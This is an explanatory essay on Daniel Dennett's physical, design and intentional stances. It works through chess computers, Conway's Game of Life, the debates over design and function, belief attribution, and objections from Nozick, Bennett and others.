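# The intentional, design and physical stances and the reality of higher-level patterns

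## Three ways to predict the same system

The physical stance, the design stance and the intentional stance are three strategies for predicting what a system will do. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) distinguished them in 1971 and refined the distinction for decades. A person taking the physical stance predicts a system's behavior from its physical state and the laws of nature. A person taking the design stance predicts it from what the system's makers, or natural selection, shaped the system to do. A person taking the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent and works out what it should do, given its beliefs and desires. Dennett also claimed that beliefs and desires are real in so far as talk of them captures patterns that make behavior easier to describe and predict. Philosophers still dispute that claim, and much of the dispute concerns how far successful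 prediction can support it.

### One chess computer, three predictions

Dennett (1971) introduced the stances in *Intentional Systems* by imagining a person who is playing chess against a computer and wants to know its next move.

From the physical stance, the player would start with the exact state of the machine's circuits, add the energy from his own move, and use the laws of physics to calculate what happens until the machine prints its reply. He need not assume that the machine works properly, or know what it is for. But he needs a full physical description, and the number of variables would overwhelm any calculator, so Dennett thought the labor pointless, though possible in principle. In practice, people reserve the physical stance for breakdowns with a simple cause, such as a computer that will not answer because it is unplugged or flooded. No other stance can predict a malfunction,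 unless a designer planned it. The player's calculation would describe the reply as ink marks on paper, not as a chess move, so he could predict every mark correctly without learning that his queen was in danger.

A player who takes the design stance ignores the machine's physics and works out what the program's instructions produce in the current position, assuming that every functional part does its job. He can divide the machine finely, into transistors and switches, or more coarsely, into multipliers and dividers or whole routines that generate strategies and test their consequences. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gave the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell by glancing at the outside when it will ring, without knowing whether a spring, a battery or sunlight drives it. The prediction would be worthless if the clock were pumped full of liquid helium, because the design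 stance covers only the behavior that the design provides for. The stance also works on living things, as when a gardener expects heavy pruning to bring denser foliage.

By 1971, according to Dennett, the best chess programs had become too complex for even their own designers to predict in this way. The player can still take the intentional stance, which means looking at the board and asking what the best move is, as he would against a person. This stance assumes that the machine works as its designers intended and that they designed it well enough to find the most rational move. The player doesn't need the wiring diagram or the program, but he does need to know the machine's goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defense), the constraints on it (the rules and the starting position) and the information it has, including any misinformation. That information may reach beyond the board. Dennett remarked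 that his own forecast might depend on whether the machine had information about his inability to see four moves ahead.

In exchange, the player gives up certainty and often detail. The program may have a weakness that makes it miss the best move, or the position may offer several equally good moves. The player may also be too weak to find the move the machine will find, as every human is against a strong chess engine today. Even then, the intentional stance rules out most of the possibilities. Dennett estimated in *True Believers* that perhaps half a dozen moves in a typical position have anything to be said for them, and he wrote in *Real Patterns* (1991) that the stance can usually eliminate "only ninety percent" of the legal moves. He offered both figures as rough estimates, not as counts from actual games.

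One person can use all three stances on the same machine. In Dennett's description of a chess computer, the opponent takes the intentional stance, the engineer who wants to improve the program takes the design stance, and the repairman takes the physical stance. The choice is practical. A player may refuse to treat the computer as rational, but he will then lose games to it.

When the predictions conflict, physical-stance predictions override design-stance predictions, which override intentional-stance predictions, according to the last footnote of *Real Patterns*. Dennett added that the more powerful predictions are less portable and usually require an unmanageable amount of computation. Suppose the player expects the machine to take his queen, because no other move makes sense. A programmer who has read the code knows of a bug that hides captures along the edge of the board, so she predicts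 a pawn move. A technician who has noticed a failing power supply predicts no move at all. The technician's prediction is correct if the power fails, and the programmer's is correct if it holds. At each lower stance, the predictor checks something assumed at the stance above.

The chess case suggests that portability, which the footnote does not define, is the range of systems a forecast covers. The player's forecast holds for any good player in that position, human or machine. The programmer's holds for any computer that runs the same program. The technician's holds only for one machine on one day, and the technician must start again with the next machine.

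### Aboutness, attitudes and folk psychology

*Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) defines intentionality as aboutness, and "intentional" has that sense in this literature rather than "on purpose". A belief can be about an iceberg, for example, which is not itself about anything. Medieval philosophers coined the term from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming. Franz Brentano revived it in the nineteenth century and claimed that everything mental has intentionality and nothing physical does.

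Aboutness differs from ordinary relations, such as sitting next to someone, because it can hold even when its object does not exist. Children can believe in Santa Claus, but nobody can sit next to him. Aboutness also depends on how the object is described. If Jones is the Mad Strangler, anyone who sits next to Jones sits next to the Mad Strangler, whatever that person thinks. But the same person can believe that Jones is harmless without believing that the Mad Strangler is harmless. Sentences about beliefs therefore break a rule that standard logic relies on, that two names for the same thing are interchangeable.

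Intentionality is already involved when the chess player credits the computer with information. Dennett pointed out that the computer must possess the information in a sense that bears on its choice of move, which takes more than storing it. A sheik who owns an English encyclopedia but knows no English possesses its information only in a sense too weak to guide what he does. Once the player grants that the computer possesses information in the stronger sense, Dennett thought it a small step to call the information beliefs and the goals desires.

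Beliefs and desires are the best-known propositional attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the general form of these attitudes as "S A that P", where S is a subject, A an attitude and P a proposition, as in "Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life". Someone else may doubt or fear the same thing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* divides the attitudes into belief-like ones, such as suspecting and expecting, and desire-like ones, such as wishing and hoping. The two kinds are usually distinguished by direction of fit. A belief that fails to match the world is mistaken, but an unsatisfied desire is not; the world would have to change to satisfy it. A prediction from the intentional stance needs both kinds. For example, a chess player's belief that a queen is undefended supports no prediction about the next move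 unless the player also wants to win pieces.

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting people in these terms. Dennett granted that it also helps people empathize with one another, organize their memories and make sense of their emotions. But he considered prediction central, and held that without it human activity would look like Brownian motion, the random jitter of particles in a fluid. R. A. Sharpe objected with examples from Proust's characters, whose predictability is hardly what makes them interesting. Dennett agreed about Proust, but replied that a surprising act is interesting only against a background of routine acts that everyone expected, much as a chess opponent's surprising move is still one of the few that were worth considering.

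One might object to extending this practice to a chess computer because the machine does not really believe anything. Dennett and Haugeland describe a common form of this objection, in which the computer's internal states represent the board only because people made the machine and use it for their own purposes. On this view its intentionality is derived, like that of a printed sentence, whereas human minds have the original kind. They call this a persuasive theme that is "not really an argument". Dennett had replied more bluntly in 1971 by defining an intentional system as one whose behavior people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, which leaves open whether it "really" has them. The player will make the same prediction whether he speaks of beliefs, "belief-analogues" or an information store. This seems to me a sufficient defense of the method.

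 It leaves open whether anything in the world answers to the word "belief".

### Centers of gravity and lost socks

Realism about beliefs is the view that beliefs exist, as planets and viruses do, and that a person who attributes one is factually right or wrong. Instrumentalism is the view that talk of beliefs is a tool, to be judged by the predictions it yields, and that it can predict well even if beliefs do not exist. *The Intentional Stance*, a page of course notes from Lancaster University, presents Dennett as an instrumentalist for whom beliefs and desires are "really constructs".

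In *True Believers*, Dennett described two views of what it is to believe that there is milk in the fridge. On the realist view, whether someone has this belief is like whether they have a virus, a fact about the inside of the body that an observer can make a good guess at. On the rival view, which he called interpretationism, it is like whether someone has style or talent, and the answer depends on the questioner's interests. Dennett thought both views were partly right and resisted choosing between them. He argued that belief is a perfectly objective phenomenon, but that only someone who adopts the intentional stance can discern it.

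To show how such a position was possible, he compared beliefs to centers of gravity. A center of gravity is a mathematical point. Nobody could cut one out of a hammer, and a ring's center of gravity lies in the empty space in the middle. Engineers still rely on such points to work out whether a crane will tip over.

*Real Patterns* quotes two philosophers who attacked Dennett's comparison with centers of gravity in 1988, from opposite sides. Peter Smith regarded centers of gravity as useful fictions. He wrote that the attraction between the Earth and the Moon does not really involve two point masses, although the falsehood is good enough for many calculations. If so, the comparison gives Dennett less than he wants, because he holds that the patterns in behavior are real. Fred Dretske was a realist about centers of gravity. The Earth pulls on every part of the Moon, and the vector sum of these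 forces acts through a point. Dretske saw nothing fictional in this, once one is clear about what the point is.

Dennett answered that "are they real?" combines two questions. The first is whether abstract objects exist at all, and the answer is the same for all of them. The second is which abstract objects are useful. To illustrate the second, he defined "Dennett's lost sock center" as the center of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he had ever lost. It is as precisely defined as a center of gravity and has the same metaphysical status, but it is useless. Scientists take centers of gravity seriously because they help to represent real forces. If that is what people mean by calling them real, then beliefs can be real in the same sense, provided that they are comparably useful.

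The sock center shows that an exact definition is not enough. But comparing beliefs to centers of gravity is weaker in another respect, because a hammer's center of gravity can be computed from the masses and positions of its parts, while no one has a formula for deriving a list of beliefs from the physical state of a brain. The case for beliefs therefore has to depend more on their usefulness in prediction than the case for centers of gravity does.

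### From Quine to "Real Patterns"

The view grew out of W. V. O. Quine's work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* recounts his best-known thought experiment, in which a translator meets a speaker of an unknown language who says "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The translator can rely only on the speaker's behavior and surroundings, which fit "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit-part" equally well. Quine concluded that no fact makes one translation the right one. His student Donald Davidson developed the exercise into what he called radical interpretation, in which the interpreter builds a theory of meaning for the speaker's whole language. Like them, Dennett started with an outsider who must work out what someone means and believes from their observable behavior.

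Dennett disagreed with Quine about whether a science of behavior may use words like "belief". Quine and the behaviorist psychologist B. F. Skinner wanted to ban them. Dennett compared using such words to taking out a loan of intelligence. A theorist who says that one part of the brain sends a "message" to another assumes that something understands the message, and has to repay the loan by explaining that understanding mechanically. Quine feared that nobody could ever give such an explanation, and Skinner thought the words had no explanatory value. Dennett recommended using them, so long as the theorist kept track of what still had to be explained.

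Dennett's account of what the stance reveals shifted over the next twenty years. *Intentional Systems* treated whether something is an intentional system as relative to the predictor's strategies, which sounds instrumentalist. *True Believers* moved closer to realism, claiming that any system whose behavior the strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense. Dennett conceded there that his earlier presentation had sometimes invited a more radical reading, which he now discouraged, that a creature could be a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one. He held that observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective matter.

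He reprinted that essay in his book *The Intentional Stance* (1987), but the book's closing chapter differs from it in emphasis. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, the philosophers Fodor and Lepore quote the chapter's sketch of an emerging consensus that there are "strictly speaking" no beliefs, although in practice nobody can do without the vocabulary. This difference helps explain why readers disagreed about his position.

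Dennett tried to make this clearer in *Real Patterns* by asking what makes any pattern real and answering in terms of compression. He called his position mild realism: beliefs are real as patterns in behavior, whether or not separate structures in the brain correspond to them. Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, groups him with Davidson as an interpretivist, someone who ties what a person believes to the norms others use to interpret that person. Dennett and Davidson differed over how much rival interpretations can disagree. Davidson compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature, whereas Dennett thought that two equally good interpretations could predict different actions. At the end of the paper, Dennett left the question of whether his view was realism or instrumentalism to anyone who still found those labels illuminating.

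Two questions remain: when each stance works, and what its success shows about what exists. Answering one does not settle the other. In 1971 Dennett advised trying the intentional stance when there is reason to think a system is well designed and little hope of predicting it from its design or its physics, but one cannot tell from this advice how accurate the predictions will be. A player who foresees the computer's next six moves by assuming that it wants to win has found a regularity in its behavior. Realists and instrumentalists can agree on that and still disagree about whether he has found a desire.

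## The physical and design stances, worked through in the Game of Life

In the Game of Life, anyone with squared paper can carry out the physical-stance calculation, at least for small patterns, and so measure exactly how much labor the design stance saves and how often it goes wrong. Nobody can do this for a chess computer. The mathematician John Horton Conway invented the game, and Martin Gardner introduced it to a wide audience in *Scientific American* in 1970. Dennett thought that every philosophy student should know it well. Despite its name, it is not a competitive game. It consists of a grid of square cells, each ON or OFF, which all update together at each tick of a clock.

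### One rule, applied by hand

A single rule determines each cell's next state from the number of its eight neighbors (including the diagonal ones) that are ON. If two are ON, the cell keeps its present state. If three are ON, the cell is ON at the next tick, whatever it was before. With any other number, it is OFF.

On an otherwise empty grid, a horizontal line of three ON cells becomes a vertical line at the next tick. The middle cell has two ON neighbors, so it stays ON. Each end cell has only one, so it goes OFF. The cells directly above and below the middle each have three, so they come ON. The cells above and below the ends each have two, so they stay OFF. Every other OFF cell has at most one and also stays OFF. By the same reasoning, the line becomes horizontal again at the following tick. This pattern, called the blinker, alternates forever if nothing disturbs it.

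That calculation takes the physical stance, which predicts Life perfectly. The rule has no exceptions and the grid has no hidden variables, so only a counting mistake can make a prediction wrong. The state of a Life grid is in plain view, but someone predicting a real machine has to discover its physical state before calculating anything. The technician who noticed the chess computer's failing power supply, for example, might easily have missed it.

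### Gliders and eaters

The simplest pattern that travels is the glider, a group of five ON cells. *Complex and Adaptive Dynamical Systems* (2008) describes how the glider returns to its original shape after four ticks, or generations, but one cell away along the diagonal. This is enough to predict that after 4,000 ticks a glider will be 1,000 cells further along the diagonal.

The same forecast from the physical stance takes far more work. The glider and all the cells it can affect at the next tick fit inside a five-by-five window. A predictor who slides this window along with the glider has to update 25 cells 4,000 times, for a total of 100,000 updates, each of which requires checking eight neighbors. Updating a fixed grid large enough for the whole trip takes more than a million cells and about four billion updates. If the grid is otherwise empty, all three methods give the same answer.

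Moving from cells to gliders changes the ontology, the list of things a description mentions. Each cell stays in place and turns ON or OFF, but at the higher level a glider moves across the grid, changing shape as it goes. Steinhart, in *The Existence of Software*, compares this to a scoreboard on which a pattern of lights moves although the bulbs stay put. He describes the glider's behavior as a loop of four shapes that shifts one cell down at one step and one cell across at another. Someone could draw a glider's whole history from this loop without knowing Conway's rule. For Dennett, whether that makes gliders real depends on his compression test.

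Another pattern, the eater, stays still until something runs into it. If a glider arrives from the right direction, the eater destroys it in four generations. William Poundstone described the steps in *The Recursive Universe* (1985), the book from which Dennett took his examples. A bridge of ON cells forms between the two patterns, then dies of overcrowding, along with part of each pattern. The eater recovers its shape, while the rest of the glider dies out. Someone who knows this can predict that only the eater will survive, without working through the steps.

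Forecasts of this kind hold only "provided nothing encroaches". A few ON cells across the glider's path at the 600th cell would falsify the forecast of 1,000. In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul considered every way of filling the cells near a glider and counted how many let it survive a single tick. The glider persists in about 183 trillion arrangements and perishes in about 144 quadrillion. It therefore survives in roughly one arrangement in 786, and even then it may change direction.

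This count gives every arrangement equal weight, so each cell around the glider has an even chance of being ON. Most Life grids settle at a much lower density. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, Beer ran 100-by-100 grids from random starting positions and found that, over a wide range of starting densities, only about three percent of the cells were ON in the long run. Almost all the initial gliders were destroyed at once. New ones soon formed, and their number peaked after about 60 ticks, but at most of those densities they had nearly died out by tick 5,000. The forecast of 1,000 cells is therefore safe on an empty grid but likely to fail on a crowded one, and the predictor has to look at the surrounding cells, because the glider's four-step loop doesn't show which kind of grid it is on.

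### A chess player made of gliders

Gliders and eaters can serve as parts of larger machines, including a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape, following a finite table of instructions. A universal Turing machine can run the program of any other, so it can compute whatever any computer can. According to LifeWiki's *Universal computer*, Conway published a proof in 1982 that Life could contain a universal computer. When Dennett wrote about it in 1991, such a machine existed only on paper. Rendell's *A Universal Turing Machine in Conway's Game of Life* describes one he completed in 2010, and LifeWiki lists a 32-bit processor from December 2024.

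Rendell explains his machine almost entirely by what its parts do. A memory cell is a loop that takes 240 generations to go around and has room for eight gliders. Two stacks serve as the tape, and each of their cells holds up to three gliders, trapped between streams of other gliders that keep knocking them back. The spacing has to fit both the streams' 30-generation cycle and the glider's four-generation cycle. Once it does, a predictor can ignore the spacing and use the instruction table, which gives what the machine will write and which way it will move along the tape for its current state and the symbol it is reading. *Emergence Explained* divides the proof that such a machine works into two corresponding parts: showing that the abstract arrangement of patterns simulates a Turing machine, and showing that the arrangement can exist on a Life grid.

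Dennett cited Poundstone's estimate that the construction would take about 10^13 cells. At one millimeter per cell, it would need a screen three kilometers across, and a viewer far enough away to see all of it could not make out individual gliders. The estimate is too high for a machine that only computes, because it covers one that also reproduces itself. Computing and reproducing are separate abilities. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) proves that some grids that, like Life, are governed by local rules can contain a universal computer but cannot support patterns that replicate.

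Dennett imagined this machine running a chess program and playing against itself. Someone who knows how the patterns encode the moves can work out what a good player would do in the position, then translate that move into the stream of gliders that will come out. Dennett estimated that predicting the same stream cell by cell would involve a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand generations, or roughly 10^18 updates.

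Each higher level of description adds a new way for a prediction to fail. A glider may hit something. Debris may drift into the Turing machine and break it, or the predictor may have misread which patterns stand for which symbols. The chess program may be bad, so that the machine loses its queen even though every glider arrives on time. None of these events breaks Conway's rule, and a predictor with enough time to update every cell would have foreseen them all.

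### Functions, faults and misuse

Dennett called the level of gliders only "analogous" to the design level, and the qualification matters because a glider that forms by chance on a random grid behaves regularly but has no function. In Rendell's memory cell, a glider's function is to carry data, and it makes sense to say that a glider has failed only when it has such a function. By the same standard, Dennett would not have called a wiring diagram a design if it showed a radio's components without indicating what they were for.

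When there is no diagram, people infer the functions by reverse engineering. They take the thing apart, ask what each piece would be good for if the whole were well designed, and check whether the answer predicts what the thing does. Someone who opens an unfamiliar typewriter might find a small bell next to a lever that the carriage strikes near the end of its travel, and guess that the bell warns the typist of the margin. If that guess is right, the bell should also ring at the end of the next line, but not in the middle.

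A part's function describes what the part does when it works. If a typewriter's bell fails to ring at the margin, its function doesn't help predict what will happen next, because a bent clapper, a snapped spring and a wad of dust each have different effects. The predictor has to open the case and look. Similarly, in Life, Steinhart compares a blinker struck by a stray glider to a computer whose processor burns out while it is counting to a million, and calls both hardware failures. The blinker's loop includes only a horizontal and a vertical step, so predicting what happens after the collision requires going back to Conway's rule. The predictor may need the physical stance only for the broken part. A repairer who has found the bent clapper can still treat the rest of the typewriter as a working design.

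When an artifact is misused, its parts may all be sound, but its original function is no longer relevant to predicting its behavior. Dennett's examples include an old sad-iron (a solid flatiron) bought as a doorstop and a mainframe computer used to anchor a boat. The mainframe makes a good anchor if it is heavy enough, whether or not it can still compute. Dennett concluded from such cases that the designer's intentions do not determine what an artifact is for.

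### Two design stances

Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010), in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, object that Dennett did not keep to this. When he predicted the chess computer from its program, he seemed to rely on what its programmers had meant it to do. He also described reverse engineering as reconstructing the original engineers' reasons. They conclude that the term "design stance" covers two strategies. In what they call the teleological design stance, the predictor assigns functions based on the predictor's own purposes and doesn't mention a designer. In the intentional designer stance, the predictor assumes somebody else assigned the functions and treats that person as a rational agent with beliefs and goals.

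People use both. After a gas explosion, investigators may report that a light switch functioned as a detonator because its spark set off the gas, although nobody designed it to do that. But some objects make sense only given what their makers believed. Vermaas and colleagues take the example of certain Babylonian vessels containing iron and copper from Vaesen and Van Amerongen (2008). Such a vessel looks like a battery if we judge it by what it would be good for. Some archaeologists think instead that it held sacred scrolls, and that its makers believed the metals would protect against divine terror. Reasoning about the best use of the materials would never lead to this hypothesis. Vaesen and Van Amerongen also reviewed psychological experiments on how people decide what an artifact is for. The psychologists agreed that people give some weight to the designer's intentions, but disagreed about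 how much.

The distinction upsets the sequence of physical, design and intentional stances. Ranked by how much they assume, the four stances are now the physical, the teleological design, the intentional and the intentional designer stance, which assumes both a functional object and a rational maker. In practice, people need not move through them in that order. An archaeologist whose battery hypothesis fails can turn to the makers' beliefs instead of the physics of iron and copper. Vermaas and colleagues give the modern example of an online form that asks a European customer for both a country and a state. The question looks irrational until the customer thinks about who wrote the form.

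They also mention a simpler repair, which is to keep three basic stances and treat the intentional designer stance as a combination of two of them. This seems the better choice. Dennett's rule that lower-stance predictions override higher ones concerns rival predictions about a single system. Someone who asks what the Babylonians believed is applying the intentional stance to the people who made the vessel, not describing the vessel itself at a higher level.

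### Whether natural selection supplies functions

Although no one designed organisms, Dennett argued in 1971 that natural selection justifies treating them as well designed. If the inhabitants of a distant planet evolved by natural selection, they will mostly respond to common events in ways that help them survive and reproduce, however little they resemble anything on Earth. He later often wrote of "Mother Nature" as the designer and took the intentional stance toward selection itself.

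Jerry Fodor replied that order can arise without a designer but design cannot, and that this is a point about the concept of design, not about theology. Matthew Ratcliffe concluded from this that the design stance derives from the intentional stance. If so, Dennett's attempt to explain how beliefs arise from evolved design would be circular, because the idea of evolved design would already include the idea of a designer with beliefs.

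Ruth Millikan argued for the opposite dependence, that the intentional stance needs support from the design stance. If an organism had come to behave rationally by sheer accident, nobody who knew this would have any reason to expect it to behave rationally tomorrow. A history of selection for rational behavior provides that reason. Dennett accepted this. Vermaas and colleagues think their distinction accommodates both sides, since Ratcliffe is plainly right about the intentional designer stance and Millikan's point needs only the teleological one. For their own definition of function, however, they follow John Searle, who held that people assign functions relative to values they impose, which for organisms are usually survival and reproduction. On Searle's view, selection explains why hearts pump blood, but pumping counts as the heart's function only because someone values survival.

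Millikan's history seems enough for prediction. Explaining the Babylonian vessels required reference to a designer because their makers may have acted on a false belief. The closest biological parallel is a trait that suited an earlier environment, which a biologist can explain by describing that environment, without attributing a mistake to anyone.

Malfunction is harder to account for, and Vermaas and colleagues concede that their distinction does not answer Lynne Rudder Baker's 1987 argument from malfunction. She argued that an artifact malfunctions only relative to what its designers or users intend. If the same is true of organisms, the design stance collapses into the intentional stance. If organisms malfunction regardless of anyone's intentions, they differ from artifacts, and the two can be treated alike only by making malfunction independent of intentions in both, which collapses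 the design stance into the physical stance. Millikan's approach suggests a way to avoid both outcomes, because on her account a heart malfunctions when it fails to do what selection favored earlier hearts for doing. That is a fact about the heart's ancestry, so it depends on nobody's intentions, and examining the heart's present physical state would not reveal it. But accepting this means giving up the uniform treatment that Dennett wanted, because a faulty typewriter bell has no such ancestry and is faulty only relative to what somebody wanted it to do.

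## The intentional stance: from beliefs and desires to a prediction

A commuter's neighbors can usually guess where she will be at ten past eight without knowing how her brain works. In *True Believers*, Dennett broke this kind of guess into steps. The predictor decides to treat the person as a rational agent, works out which beliefs she ought to have, given her place in the world and her purposes, and then does the same for her desires. The predictor then works out what she ought to do given those beliefs and desires, and expects her to do it. "Ought" here refers to what a rational agent in her position would believe, want and do, and has no moral sense.

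### Filling in the beliefs and desires

To assign beliefs, the predictor assumes the person believes every truth that matters to her interests and that her experience has given her a chance to learn. Both conditions exclude many truths. Sheltered people tend not to know about the things others kept from them. Dennett could easily have counted the people in spectacles and the people in trousers in a room, but he usually did not know the ratio because it did not interest him. When a truth meets both conditions, people are reluctant to accept that someone missed it. A man who was present, awake and sighted when someone loaded a gun would need an extraordinary story to convince anyone that he thought it was empty.

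This rule yields only true beliefs. A false belief needs a separate explanation of how it arose, which starts with something like an illusion, a lie or a fading memory and otherwise consists mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes there is a snake on the barstool also believes, correctly, that he is in a bar, that the stool is less than a yard away, and that he seems to see a snake on it. Dennett guessed that the rule covers more than nine-tenths of anyone's beliefs, though he doubted that anyone could count them.

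To attribute desires, the predictor starts with those that nearly everyone has and that people rarely ask about, such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. The predictor then adds desires for whatever the person believes to be the best means of satisfying them. A bizarre or self-destructive desire, like a false belief, needs a special explanation. Without language, nobody could attribute a desire as specific as Dennett's example of wanting a two-egg mushroom omelet with a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. But speech can also make a desire look more exact than it was. A diner who asks for baked beans has no number of beans in mind, but would have to choose one if waiters always asked how many.

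The two lists depend on each other. Which truths are relevant depends on what the person wants, and what she wants depends partly on what she believes. In 1971 Dennett acknowledged this circularity and named three things that keep the attributions from being arbitrary: the creature's needs for survival, the regularities in its behavior, and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well.

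### The bus stop that moved

Suppose Anna takes the 8:10 bus to work every weekday from a stop outside a bakery. Overnight, the council closes the street and moves the stop around the corner, and a worker tapes a notice to the pole at the old stop. A neighbor who saw all this wants to predict what Anna will do.

The neighbor assumes that she is rational and asks what she has had the chance to learn. After years of catching this bus, she knows the route, the stop and the time. But she was asleep when the workers came, and she can't see the bakery from her door, so she falsely believes that the bus will stop there at 8:10. This belief rests on true ones: the bus has always stopped there, the timetable lists the stop, and nobody has told her of a change. She wants to keep her job, and therefore wants to arrive by nine.

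The neighbor predicts that Anna will walk to the bakery shortly before 8:10. She will see the notice there, which will normally give her a true belief about the new stop. The neighbor can then repeat the procedure with the corrected belief and predict that she will walk around the corner.

If she goes straight to the new stop instead, the neighbor will probably suppose that somebody told her. People whose predictions fail look first for a difference in information or priorities, as Dennett observed, and only later question the other person's rationality. If Anna reads the notice and keeps waiting at the old pole, the neighbor may wonder whether she left her glasses at home. With enough adjustments of this kind, the method could accommodate almost anything she did. An adjustment is worth making only if it predicts something more, such as Anna squinting at her phone. (What to do about people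 who really are irrational is a harder matter, which Dennett set aside in *True Believers*.)

Even when we attribute the right beliefs and desires, we can seldom predict a single act from them. Anna might walk to the new stop, phone for a taxi or go home and work there, but she is very unlikely to wait until noon. Dennett granted that the method cannot predict a stock trader's exact purchases or the exact words of a politician's speech, though it may let us predict with great confidence that the trader will not buy utilities today or that the politician will side with the unions.

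He considered this lack of detail a strength, because it lets predictions build on one another. If the US secretary of state announced that he was a paid agent of the KGB, the event would be unprecedented, but anyone could predict that the president would confer with the cabinet and relieve the secretary of his duties, that reporters would write about it, and that readers would send letters to the editor. None of these predictions depends on the exact words or movements that came before it.

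### What the Martians would miss

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected by imagining Martians who don't need the intentional stance because they understand people as thoroughly as an engineer understands a thermostat. As Dennett told the story, they track the particles that make up Wall Street and calculate, days ahead, which ink marks will report the closing Dow Jones average, without ever treating anyone as believing or wanting anything. If people are believers only because the intentional stance works on them, and the Martians have no use for it, then people seem to be believers only relative to observers with human limitations.

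Dennett replied that the Martians would miss something objective. When a broker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate. But he could have dialed or worded the order differently, or somebody else could have placed it, without changing what the market did next. Martians who do not see this miss a real pattern. Dennett compared them to someone who does not realize that various kinds of spark plug would work in the same engine.

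He also imagined a human and a Martian competing to predict what will happen after a telephone call. They hear Mrs. Gardner answer the phone in her kitchen and ask whether the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner. She tells the caller to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian, which makes the same prediction but only after calculating many details, including that the car will slow down at an intersection five miles away and so avoid a collision.

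Dennett pointed out that his own story has a flaw, because a Martian who competes with a human already treats that human as having beliefs and wanting to win. Dennett concluded that the Martians could not lack the concepts of belief and desire, since any beings who observe, predict and communicate must take the intentional stance toward themselves. At most, they might fail to apply those concepts to people. A member of his audience in Oxford noted that the Martian could also have calculated what the human would say. Dennett agreed, but thought the Martian would still be baffled that a mechanism with so little information had produced a true sentence.

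How much the argument proves depends on what else the Martians calculate. Anyone able to compute the market's actual future could presumably also compute what would have happened if the broker had dialed with his other hand. Martians who never compute such alternatives are ignorant of facts about the world, while those who compute all of them know those facts as an enormous list and seem to lack only a short way of stating it. Beings with unlimited time and memory might not want a shorter statement, but they might still want an explanation. They could foresee every correct guess that humans make about dinner guests without having any general account of why the guesses are so often correct.

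So the argument shows that the regularity exists regardless of who is watching, and that it explains something. To conclude that a Martian with the complete list would still be missing a further item, the belief, Dennett also needs to claim that an efficient description that works is enough to make a pattern real.

*Grokking the Intentional Stance* is an online summary of Dennett's essay for readers interested in AI safety. It takes the Martian case to show that whether a system has intentions depends partly on the observer's ability to model it. Dennett drew nearly the opposite lesson, that only the need for the stance varies with the observer.

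### Lecterns, thermostats and unity

If predictive success is all it takes to be a believer, there may be far too many believers. Dennett's own examples extend to clams that stay shut until they are convinced that danger has passed, and apple trees that are cautious about concluding that spring has arrived. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants the best path to the ground but can be tricked into taking a worse one.

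Dennett raised this problem himself, using the lectern in the hall where he was lecturing. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. If it were rational, it would not move, and it did not. Dennett did not count this as a success, because the intentional stance has to provide predictive power that the predictor did not already have. Everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and he had chosen the belief and desire to fit. If someone had wheeled it away, he could have given it a desire to travel instead.

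The thermostat is harder to classify than the lectern. A householder who knows nothing about wiring can predict that the boiler will go off by supposing that the thermostat wants the room at 65 degrees and believes that it has reached 65. An engineer who knows when the switch opens gains nothing by supposing this. The reason for excluding the lectern would therefore make the thermostat an intentional system for the householder but not for the engineer, which is the kind of relativity that Dennett wanted to avoid.

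Dennett kept the thermostat as the most degenerate case of a believer, differing from people only in degree. It might have half a dozen beliefs, and even those hardly concern temperature, since the same mechanism with other connections could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. But suppose engineers give it an eye that recognizes shivering occupants, an ear for complaints, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is cold, and then have it buy its own fuel and check the weather stripping. With each addition, it could do fewer other jobs without changes to its internal organization. Dennett held that there is no "magic moment" in this series when the device acquires a real representation of the world.

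Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), wanted a firmer limit on the use of intentional concepts. He agreed with most of Dennett's philosophy of mind, but he asked why anyone should explain behavior by beliefs when a chemical explanation is deeper and more precise. He answered that beliefs and desires can unify episodes that otherwise have little in common. His "unity condition" made this a requirement, so that intentional concepts are legitimate only when they unify such episodes.

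A sea creature might wave its tentacles and bring them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, so there is no reason to mention a belief about food. Another animal might respond to various smells and sounds by running, swimming, climbing or killing, depending on the occasion. These situations have only one thing in common, which is that the animal can do something to get food, and its movements are alike only in getting it. Bennett allowed for mistakes by including situations that are similar, given the animal's senses, to ones in which it really could get food.

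The condition also helps us decide what an animal believes. A monkey that gives an alarm call may want its companions to think that a leopard is near, or it may only want them to climb a tree. If the companions can use the information about the leopard in several ways, and the monkey calls whenever any of those uses is possible, then the common factor in the calls is the leopard rather than the climbing.

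In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, Dennett (1993) replied to Bennett that what one theorist calls a unifying concept may strike another as inflated shorthand for a list of tropisms (fixed responses to particular stimuli). He also thought his own constraints, which were to assume rationality and to attribute no more than the behavior requires, already covered what was right in Bennett's proposal.

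Anyone can rewrite a finite record of behavior as a list of reflexes, but Bennett had considered how the two descriptions differ in predicting new behavior. Suppose the hunting animal meets a new sign of food and would have to dig to get the food. The list of past reflexes gives no reason to expect digging. The goal of getting food does, provided that evolution or learning has given the animal ways of getting food beyond those already seen. If it digs, the intentional description has predicted something that the list could not. Later researchers have looked for numerical versions of such tests.

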